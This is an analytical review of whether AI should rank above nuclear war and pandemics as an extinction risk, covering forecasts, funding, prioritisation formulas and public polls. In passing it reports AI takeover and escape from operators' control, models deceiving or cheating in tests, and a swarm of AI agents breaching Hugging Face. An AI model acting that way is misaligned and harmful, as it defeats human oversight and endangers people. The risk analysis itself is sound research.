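Some XPT forecasters argued that an AI system would gain little by hunting down people in remote places such as the Sahara, where about two million people live. If they are right, the gap in extinction risk between AI and the other threats is smaller. The gap in existential risk might not be, because existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, which the tournament's extinction question did not cover. Such futures are much easier to imagine after an AI takeover than after a pandemic.

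The experts gave higher figures but ranked the risks in much the same order. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. In both groups' estimates, extinction from AI was therefore a little over five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, although the groups disagreed greatly about how likely either was.

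In the tournament, experts on nuclear and biological risk put the risk of extinction from AI at 2%, well above the 0.55% for nuclear war, according to the breakdown by specialism in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their estimate matters because AI experts might take their own subject more seriously than other people do.

Part of this agreement may come from how the organisers found the experts. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is widespread. Only 9% of the superforecasters had, so their ranking is better evidence that AI ranks first as an extinction risk. There is much less agreement about which risk ranks second. Ord thought engineered pandemics were 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven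 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction.

Participants also divided up imaginary budgets. Given an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The organisers then asked how to split $50 billion if nothing were already being spent on any of these threats. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI risk was underfunded at the time, even if they thought it deserved less than nuclear risk overall.

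All these forecasts were made before ChatGPT, and the participants underestimated AI's progress. A follow-up survey gives some idea of how much that matters. The superforecasters who answered it put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% under the same condition. Being certain that AGI would arrive by then would probably have widened AI's lead over the other threats, but the superforecasters' estimate would still have been far below Ord's 10%.

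### Newer forecasts depend on how fast AI advances

The LEAP panel returned to the comparison in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance that more than 10% of people would die within a five-year period, first because of AI and then from any cause. They did this for two of the panel's 2030 scenarios, one with slow AI progress and one with rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

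In the slow world, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid world, the estimates were 5% and 10%, with 15% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total. The median share was 67% in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one.

With a 67% share, AI accounts for more than all other causes combined, but if its share is 30%, nuclear war or pandemics could rank first, as nuclear war did among the superforecasters in 2022. On this measure, the experts' ranking depends on how far AI advances in the next four years.

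Each set of figures assumes one of the two worlds, so an overall forecast depends on how likely each world is. Someone who gave the rapid world a 25% chance and the slow one a 75% chance would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, while someone who gave each a 50% chance would put it at 6%.

### Estimates of the danger from AI alone

Several other estimates cover AI but not nuclear war or disease, so they cannot be used to rank these risks. They do help show whether the XPT's figures for AI are out of date.

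| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date in the basic question | 5% or 10%, depending on wording (medians) |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | by late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
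| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | within ten years | over 10% |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control of AI | within three years | 15% |

The survey of AI researchers has the broadest base. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and the results appeared in a journal in October 2025. They chose people for their publications, not for any interest in risk, and most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. On another question, 68% thought that machines better than humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. The respondents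 know a great deal about AI but, as Grace and colleagues point out, are not experts in forecasting.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts came from 37 countries (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*) and included staff of large companies, government safety institutes and universities (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. For dangerous capabilities, they estimated a 21.5% chance without extra precautions and 12% with practical, cost-effective ones.

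Each panelist rated the severity of risks only within their own expertise. People who choose to specialise in a danger may well rate it higher than others would. When the researchers asked everyone to name three top concerns from the whole list, no more than 27% of the panel chose any single risk.

Of the AI safety leaders attending a summit on existential risk, 59 agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers invited them because they already worked on these risks, so their median of 25% reflects the beliefs of a committed community. That figure also covers every cause, not only AI. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and some respondents distinguished sharply between extinction and permanent disempowerment, the two outcomes in the question. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

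Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". It reports that he personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade, though he considered the risk from existing models low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that the figure is not an official Anthropic estimate. Hinton called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

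The AI experts in the XPT put extinction from AI at 1.1% by 2050, so Hubinger's estimate is about ten times as high for a period less than half as long. But he volunteered his figure after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over the danger. Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", in a post quoted by Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Alarmed people have more reason to publish a number than others do, so a collection of volunteered estimates will make a field look more worried than a survey of it would.

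Christiano's figures also come from September. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports that he put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, which implies that the yearly risk rises to about 6% in the second and third years. The "coin flip" in his November lecture does not contradict the 15%, because it was a separate estimate for development at the greatest possible speed. His worry is more striking than most because, according to Semafor, he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

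These newer estimates are mostly higher than the XPT's, but AI's progress can explain only part of the difference. The AI researchers answered in 2023, before most of that progress, and their median was already at or above the 3% estimated by the XPT's AI experts. Also, no group in the table answered the same question as the tournament participants.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI takeover by counting past cases, as an insurer can for house fires. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds like expert knowledge, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Christiano likewise said, in the lecture published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), that there was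 no quantitative model or comparable set of past events to consult, and that any number was someone's subjective opinion.

Gold's objection applies to the other threats too, since humanity has never gone extinct from any cause. But researchers have records of past pandemics and asteroid impacts, and about eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons, including several near misses. They can use this evidence to ask how much worse a disaster of each kind would have to be to kill everyone. There have been no smaller AI catastrophes to study in this way. This makes the estimates for AI less reliable, but it gives no reason to think they are too high rather than too low.

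The estimates also concern very different outcomes. COVID-19 killed millions of people. An AI disaster on that scale would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study but fall far short of the roughly 800 million deaths that the XPT and LEAP required. The Delphi panel's 21.5% is about sixty times the 0.35% chance that the XPT's AI experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030, yet one person could consistently hold both views. Saeri and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the two.

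Lowering the threshold of harm can change which group is more worried. In 2022, superforecasters gave a far lower chance of extinction from AI than experts did. But in LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert.

The Delphi study's panel did not estimate the combined chance of its 24 risks, and the separate figures can't simply be added up because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and one race between companies could make many of the risks worse at once. If 18 separate disasters each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 85%, but if the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one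 would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

Wording can matter as much as the definition. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues also asked one group how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and another how likely this was to happen specifically because people could not control AI. The second event is narrower, so it cannot be more likely, yet 51% of the people asked about it gave it more than a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the broader one. That gap is small enough that it might be due to chance.

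The largest wording effect came from a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT. Some respondents estimated extinction risks as percentages and others as odds, such as 1 in 1,000. Estimates given as odds were about a million times lower, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One of the institute's staff replied that the wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but that researchers had hardly studied forecasts of very low probabilities.

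If superforecasters were even slightly prone to the same effect, their 0.38% figure for AI could be badly wrong, but their ranking of the causes would be more reliable. A habit of inflating small probabilities would also have raised their figures for nuclear war and pathogens, probably by more, because those figures were smaller to begin with. AI's true lead would then be larger than the table suggests.

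### When AI changes the other risks

Ranking risks by cause works less well when a disaster has more than one cause. If someone used an AI system to design a virus that killed a billion people, the deaths could count towards the risk from AI or from engineered pandemics. Forecasters in the XPT listed bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so their estimates of the risk from AI probably include some wars and pandemics.

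LEAP's panelists disagreed about the same thing. Those who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every path to disaster that they could hardly imagine a disaster without it. Others treated nuclear war and disease as substantial dangers apart from AI. Two panelists could therefore expect the same future and still attribute very different shares of the risk to AI.

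The clearest estimate of how AI might increase another risk concerns epidemics. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher rate.

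OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists on the test by April 2025, though most of the experts did not expect this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers mean that the higher figure already applies. But on hearing the result, they might have decided that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought, since solving problems on paper is easier than growing a virus. The study also concerns epidemics thousands of times smaller than one that would kill a tenth of humanity, and the risk of the largest epidemics need not rise by the same factor.

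The same figures show the problem with dividing the risk between causes. If the yearly risk is 1.5%, removing AI's contribution would cut it by 1.2 percentage points, and preventing anyone from making or releasing a dangerous pathogen would cut it by the full 1.5. These reductions add up to 2.7 points, more than the total risk, because most of the risk requires both the AI system and the pathogen. People working on AI and people working on pandemics could therefore each truthfully claim that their field could prevent most of these epidemics.

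The institute's experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law also required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The first safeguard looks like AI safety and the second like ordinary biosecurity.

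There are no comparable numbers for AI's effect on nuclear war. Some XPT forecasters feared that overconfident armed forces would use AI in strategic planning without understanding it. Others thought AI might make a nuclear first strike less feasible, or have little effect on deterrence. For climate change, the Delphi panel gave AI-related environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 even with practical precautions, and one panelist cited the energy large models consume. Because the study's threshold for "catastrophic" is low, that figure is very weak evidence about whether AI could turn climate change into an existential catastrophe.

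AI might also reduce these risks. It could speed up vaccine design, detect outbreaks earlier or make clean energy cheaper. If it did this well, long-term work on other threats would lose some of its value. Suppose the yearly risk of a pandemic would otherwise stay constant for a century, and AI cuts it by 90% after twenty years. The century's total pandemic risk would then equal that of 28 years at the original rate, so a permanent safeguard would prevent only 28% as much harm as it would without AI. Work on making AI safe would look more important by comparison.

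But AI could increase the same risk before reducing it. If it raised the yearly risk fivefold for ten years, those ten years would carry as much risk as fifty ordinary ones. Anyone who expected AI to do this would have a strong reason to work on pandemics immediately. None of the rankings by cause takes the order of events into account, though it matters a great deal.

AI's interaction with other risks does give AI work one advantage. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into the model could reduce all of these dangers at once. A DNA-screening law doesn't prevent cyberattacks, but it works whichever AI system an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. By contrast, attackers can avoid a safeguard in one company's model once an equally capable model is available without it.

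## Should the largest risk get the most effort?

Even if AI is the most likely cause of human extinction, as most of the forecasters think, the next researcher or million dollars might do more good elsewhere. The size of a problem shows how much the world would gain by solving all of it, but a single donor or worker solves only a little more of it.

People who compare causes usually look at scale (here, the probability of an existential catastrophe), tractability and neglectedness. The three combine into a simple formula if returns diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, because early arrivals take the easiest and most useful projects. If R is the risk, T its tractability and E the current effort, total progress grows in line with R × T × ln E. The gain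 from one more unit is the slope of that curve:

value of one more unit ∝ R × T ÷ E

Suppose a 3-point risk already receives 600 units of effort, a 0.5-point risk receives 50, and the two are equally tractable. One more unit of effort yields 3 ÷ 600 = 0.005 on the larger risk and 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01 on the smaller one, so the smaller risk should get that unit. If work on the larger risk were twice as tractable, the extra unit would yield the same on either risk.

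The larger risk should still get most of the total. The two yields become equal when effort is proportional to risk, so out of 650 units, about 557 would go to the larger risk and 93 to the smaller. AI can therefore deserve the most money overall even if the next dollar should go to something else.

The formula also has a flaw, since it gives infinite value to the first unit of effort on any untouched problem, even a hopeless one. It may not fit very small fields either, because the first researcher, with no colleagues, data or funders, often achieves less than the tenth. The formula works best for comparing fields that already exist.

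### How much effort each risk receives

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, 600 of them in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same author counted 400 in 2022. The estimate comes from listing organisations and using their websites to estimate how many staff work on the subject. This method misses academics who study AI safety without using the label, and it overcounts broad institutes where only some staff work on it.

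80,000 Hours also suspects an undercount and puts the number at a few thousand. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. But most WHO employees do not work on pandemics that could end civilisation, so a like-for-like comparison would make AI look less neglected.

Funding has grown faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders, whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give through one another, and many of the figures are best guesses. They also leave out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams.

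More than half of it comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to AI safety, security and training new people at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. By the formula, tripling the effort cuts the value of the next dollar to a third, unless estimates of the risk or its tractability have risen as much.

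Nuclear risk gets far less philanthropic funding. Foundations gave roughly $50 million a year in the late 2010s, about half of it from the MacArthur Foundation, which announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, January 2026) announced awards to 20 organisations. A new consortium of funders received nearly 500 applications for its first round. It found over $68 million worth of promising proposals but gave out $5.4 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

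Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that $29.4 million of the fund's $34.2 million that year went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and under $0.2 million to other global catastrophic risks.

The table uses these figures in the formula to compare AI with nuclear war. It uses $1.85 billion for AI, assumes equal tractability, and takes the risk estimates from Ord and from the XPT superforecasters. The $4 billion for governments is only an illustration.

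| Risk estimates | Effort counted for nuclear war | Where one more dollar does more |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $50 million from foundations | nuclear war, by about 7 times |
| Superforecasters | the same, plus $4 billion from governments | AI, by about 11 times |
| Ord | $50 million from foundations | AI, by about 3 times |

The answer therefore depends on whose estimates one believes and on whether an arms-control official's salary counts as the same kind of effort as a grant to an independent critic. Including government spending on AI safety would shift the middle row back towards prioritising nuclear war. Anyone who calls AI "neglected" in late 2026 needs to specify the comparison.

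### Has AI drawn money and people from other causes?

AI can hardly have caused the nuclear field's largest funding loss, because MacArthur announced its departure more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Toma (2022) predicted a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even allowing for new funders. Some of the replacement money comes from people who also fund AI safety. Carnegie Corporation of New York lists Longview Philanthropy among the founders of the nuclear consortium, and Longview had aimed to move $200 million in 2026, mostly to AI work.

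Coefficient Giving has increased both AI's share of its funding and the amount it gives to other causes. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it is on track for $2 billion in 2026. So AI has gone from about a third of the total to about half, while funding for other causes has risen from roughly $650 million to nearly $1 billion.

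The evidence of displacement is stronger at the SFF. The cause-by-cause breakdown gives its author's impression that the fund used to support more work on nuclear war and on general resilience to catastrophe, and that many of its former grantees have recently switched mainly to AI. The breakdown doesn't analyse earlier years as carefully, but the impression fits the incentives, because an organisation that can work on several risks will tend to choose those that attract funding.

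Competition for people may matter more than competition for money. AI safety leaders at a summit in February 2026 broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not funding, was limiting their field. A policy analyst who moves from arms control to AI leaves a vacancy that a larger grant may not fill. Money could soon become even less scarce. Smith cites an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away $37 billion a year, and every cause would be looking for staff at the same time.

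### Does work on AI risk reduce it?

Of the three factors, tractability has the least evidence behind it. 80,000 Hours is optimistic because people decide how to design and deploy AI systems and so have some influence over the result. That is a good reason to think the problem is not hopeless, but it doesn't show how much another thousand researchers would achieve.

The Delphi panel thought that practical measures would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities, and the biosecurity experts thought two safeguards would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic by about two-thirds. Both estimates assume that companies and governments adopt the measures, so the value of more effort depends on how much it raises the chance that they will.

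Safety research has produced measurable results on existing systems. Training on human ratings, for example, makes models follow instructions much better, and researchers can count how often a model deceives or cheats before and after a change. Growiec and Prettner doubt that such results will carry over to transformative AI. They argue that training on human ratings will not scale to it, and that people must get its goals right on the first critical attempt because they could no longer intervene afterwards. If they are right, researchers can measure progress only on systems less dangerous than the ones they are worried about.

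The field's overall record does not settle the matter either. The number of people working in it nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, while most estimates of the danger stayed high or rose. But AI also advanced enormously in those years, and no one knows what would have happened with fewer researchers. There are signs that the expertise is useful, at least for tasks far short of preventing a takeover. When a swarm of AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving helped to start, as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach.

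Unfunded projects give a rough idea of what the next dollar would buy. The nuclear consortium's first round covered about 8% of the money its promising applicants wanted. In AI, the platform grantmaking.ai split $1 million among 33 of 581 applications, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. Both fields had more good projects than those rounds could fund. But larger AI funders are expanding quickly. The SFF recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, after expecting to give at most $28 million.

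Even people who agree that AI comes first disagree about where additional resources should go. At the February summit, 43 of 59 leaders wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the group leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by AI systems themselves, mainly because those who expected AGI later wanted to spend less on it.

### The objection that extinction talk distracts from present harms

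Other critics worry more about the harm AI already does than about nuclear or biological risk. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the Center for AI Safety's statement on the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that AI might be making a catastrophe more likely, but argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. Most of the signatories, they said, seemed to believe that runaway AI still required a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate, while AI was already causing harm that people could reduce now. They also thought that people would misuse AI dangerously long before any system acted alone, and that the rules company leaders were proposing would entrench those companies' power.

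*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose. Making extinction from AI a global priority would therefore take attention from surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers, and also from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Policies can also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might help to contain a dangerous system, but it could also make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. The essay doesn't call for an end to research on existential risk from AI, but it opposes giving that risk the same priority as nuclear war and pandemics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the UK House of Lords has likewise said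 that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of this objection on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely and how serious these would be.

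The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in the third. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

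One result did point the other way. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses, and the larger third study found no such effect. The experiments show only that reading five headlines doesn't make people care consistently less about present harms straight afterwards. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than this evidence when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

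A survey can't show much about budgets and laws, because participants can rate every danger higher without giving anything up. A parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose, and so does a foundation with one grant left. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. To find out, someone would have to compare what legislatures and funders did before and after extinction became a prominent topic, and estimate what they would have done if it hadn't.

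Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety would probably not otherwise have gone to reducing present-day AI harms. Coefficient Giving's other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so AI safety more likely takes money from those. Work on present-day harms and work on existential risk are more likely to compete for legislators' time, though some laws address both. For instance, a duty to report serious incidents would cover a biased hiring system as well as a system that escapes its operators' control.

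The argument that present harms are more urgent is weaker than it was in 2023, when extinction from AI seemed distant to most people who discussed it. If Christiano is roughly right about the next three years, extinction is urgent too. The worry about concentrated power does not depend on timelines and may have grown stronger. There is also a practical case for talking about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that jobs, relationships and mental health engage the public more than extinction does. Even someone who cares mainly about extinction might campaign on those issues.

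### Thorstad's argument: high risk, low reward

Thorstad has also questioned the value of reducing existential risk from any source. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts his opponents' ethical assumptions for the sake of argument, including the full value of future lives, but disputes their calculations.

In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. Anyone who gets through this century gains v and then faces the same odds again, so survival is worth v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v and so on, which adds up to v ÷ r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Multiplying the two gives the value of the cut:

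(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that humanity would probably not last long after being saved, and these two effects cancel out. A cut of fixed size, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth less when the risk is higher. At a risk of 20% per century, it is worth a hundredth of what it would be at 0.2%.

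Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives, assuming that humanity could last another billion years with a billion people alive at a time. If the risk were 20% in every century, the same cut would be worth 50 lives.

Thorstad considers several ways to defend the larger figure. Future centuries might be more valuable than this one, or people might lower the risk in every century at once. Neither adds much value while the risk stays high. Even permanently lowering the risk from 20% to 18% per century is worth only five-ninths as much as one century.

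The idea of a "time of perils", usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, does help. On this view, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but will be safe if it survives the next few centuries. The table gives Thorstad's values, in centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
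|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how greater wisdom would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. The economic writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as some do on clean air. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology, not from consumption, and that countries tend to underspend on safety when the whole world shares the benefit.

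The one reason he leaves aside is the most relevant here. Some people expect AI itself to end the dangerous period. Bostrom, for example, has suggested that advanced AI could put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If that happened this century, the danger would be shorter than in any column of the table, and survival could be worth an enormous amount. But an authority that nobody could remove is also one of the catastrophes people fear from AI. The argument works only if the authority is good as well as permanent, and if the risk stays close to zero for thousands of centuries.

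Even then, the safe period would not by itself be a reason to prioritise AI over other threats. Humanity also has to avoid nuclear war and pandemics to reach it, so cutting either of those risks by one percentage point would be as valuable as cutting AI risk by the same amount. Thorstad's argument is mainly about whether existential-risk work is more valuable than work on poverty or disease. AI work has a special advantage only if it also makes the safe period more likely to arrive, or better once it does.

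### Counting only people alive now

The case for protecting people alive today doesn't depend on a time of perils. Suppose ten years of spending at the 2026 rate, $18.5 billion in total, cut the risk of extinction during their lifetimes by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save eight million of them in expectation, at about $2,300 per life, which is comparable with the best malaria charities. If the same money cut the risk by only a hundredth of a point, each life would cost $23,000, still far less than the millions of dollars that rich countries' safety regulations often cost per life saved. These figures are averages, and with diminishing returns the last dollar would do less than the average one.

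This case avoids both Thorstad's objection and most of the worry about cluelessness over the distant future, but its success depends on tractability. It also changes how AI compares with other threats. If only present people count, killing a fifth of humanity is a fifth as bad as killing everyone, whereas on Parfit's view extinction is far more than five times as bad. The superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear war only as a cause of extinction. On their figures, nuclear war would cause more expected deaths than AI if the average catastrophe short of extinction killed more than about 14% of people. So someone who stopped counting future generations could, for that reason alone, switch their priority from AI to nuclear war. On Ord's figures, AI would be much harder to overtake.

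Growiec and Prettner use welfare economics to reach a conclusion similar to that of the present-people case, without limiting it to people alive today. They ask what a planner acting for humanity would pay to avoid extinction by AI, assuming a realistic dislike of risk. The planner would pay a great deal even if extinction were unlikely, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk could not be brought to zero. The planner would gamble on AI only if growing wealth could keep making people better off without limit. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends too little on AI safety. That follows only if more spending would make AI safer, which the planner's willingness to pay doesn't show.

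### Spreading effort over several risks

If returns diminish, the best way to spend a large budget is to divide it among the risks so that another dollar would do equal good on any of them. A donor with $10,000 can still give it all to the best cause, because a gift of that size barely affects how neglected the cause is. Coefficient Giving can make a cause less neglected within a month, so diminishing returns matter a great deal to it. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith that part of the reason it doesn't spend more on American democracy is that the subject is less neglected.

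Uncertainty is a less straightforward reason to spread effort. Investors diversify to avoid large losses, but a funder who wants to save as many lives as possible in expectation doesn't have that reason. Uncertainty matters more when a mistake would be slow to correct. If nuclear experts leave the field for lack of grants and the risk of war then rises, new money will not replace their experience within a year. Supporting some work on every serious risk keeps people available who could expand it quickly.

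Some precautions are also useful whichever forecast proves right. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would still be valuable if AI progress stalled, whereas a budget spent entirely on research into controlling superintelligence would lose much of its value.

Funders can spread their money too thinly. Toma argues that large commitments over several years let organisations try new approaches in a way that small, restricted grants do not. The nuclear consortium's 12 projects received about $450,000 each, enough to pay a few people for a year or two but not to build an institution.

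## Does the public doubt the risk because it underestimates AI?

The claim that the public doubts the risk because it underestimates AI is true only if many people doubt the risk, they expect too little of AI, and their low expectations cause the doubt. Any of these conditions could be false. For example, someone who thinks chatbots are overrated may still worry about what criminals will do with them.

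### How many people doubt the danger

Most Americans say they are worried about the risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll from the same month, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 17% thought this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Among Donald Trump's voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk, although Trump has called such warnings a hoax.

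The 17% are far more alarmed than most specialists, since the median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%. It is harder to know what the 26% meant, because a "moderate" risk might be 5% to one person and 40% to another.

Fewer people agree when pollsters ask a more demanding question, such as whether extinction is likely. In an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. These results are fairly consistent, with roughly a third of Americans treating extinction as a serious prospect, another third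 uneasy about it, and most of the rest not worried.

Opinion is similar in other rich countries. Politico's pollsters put the same question to people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Between 55% and 65% in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, while between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent (Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026, in Ukrainian). In a separate British poll, 37% wanted a pause in developing the most powerful AI until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether (LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*).

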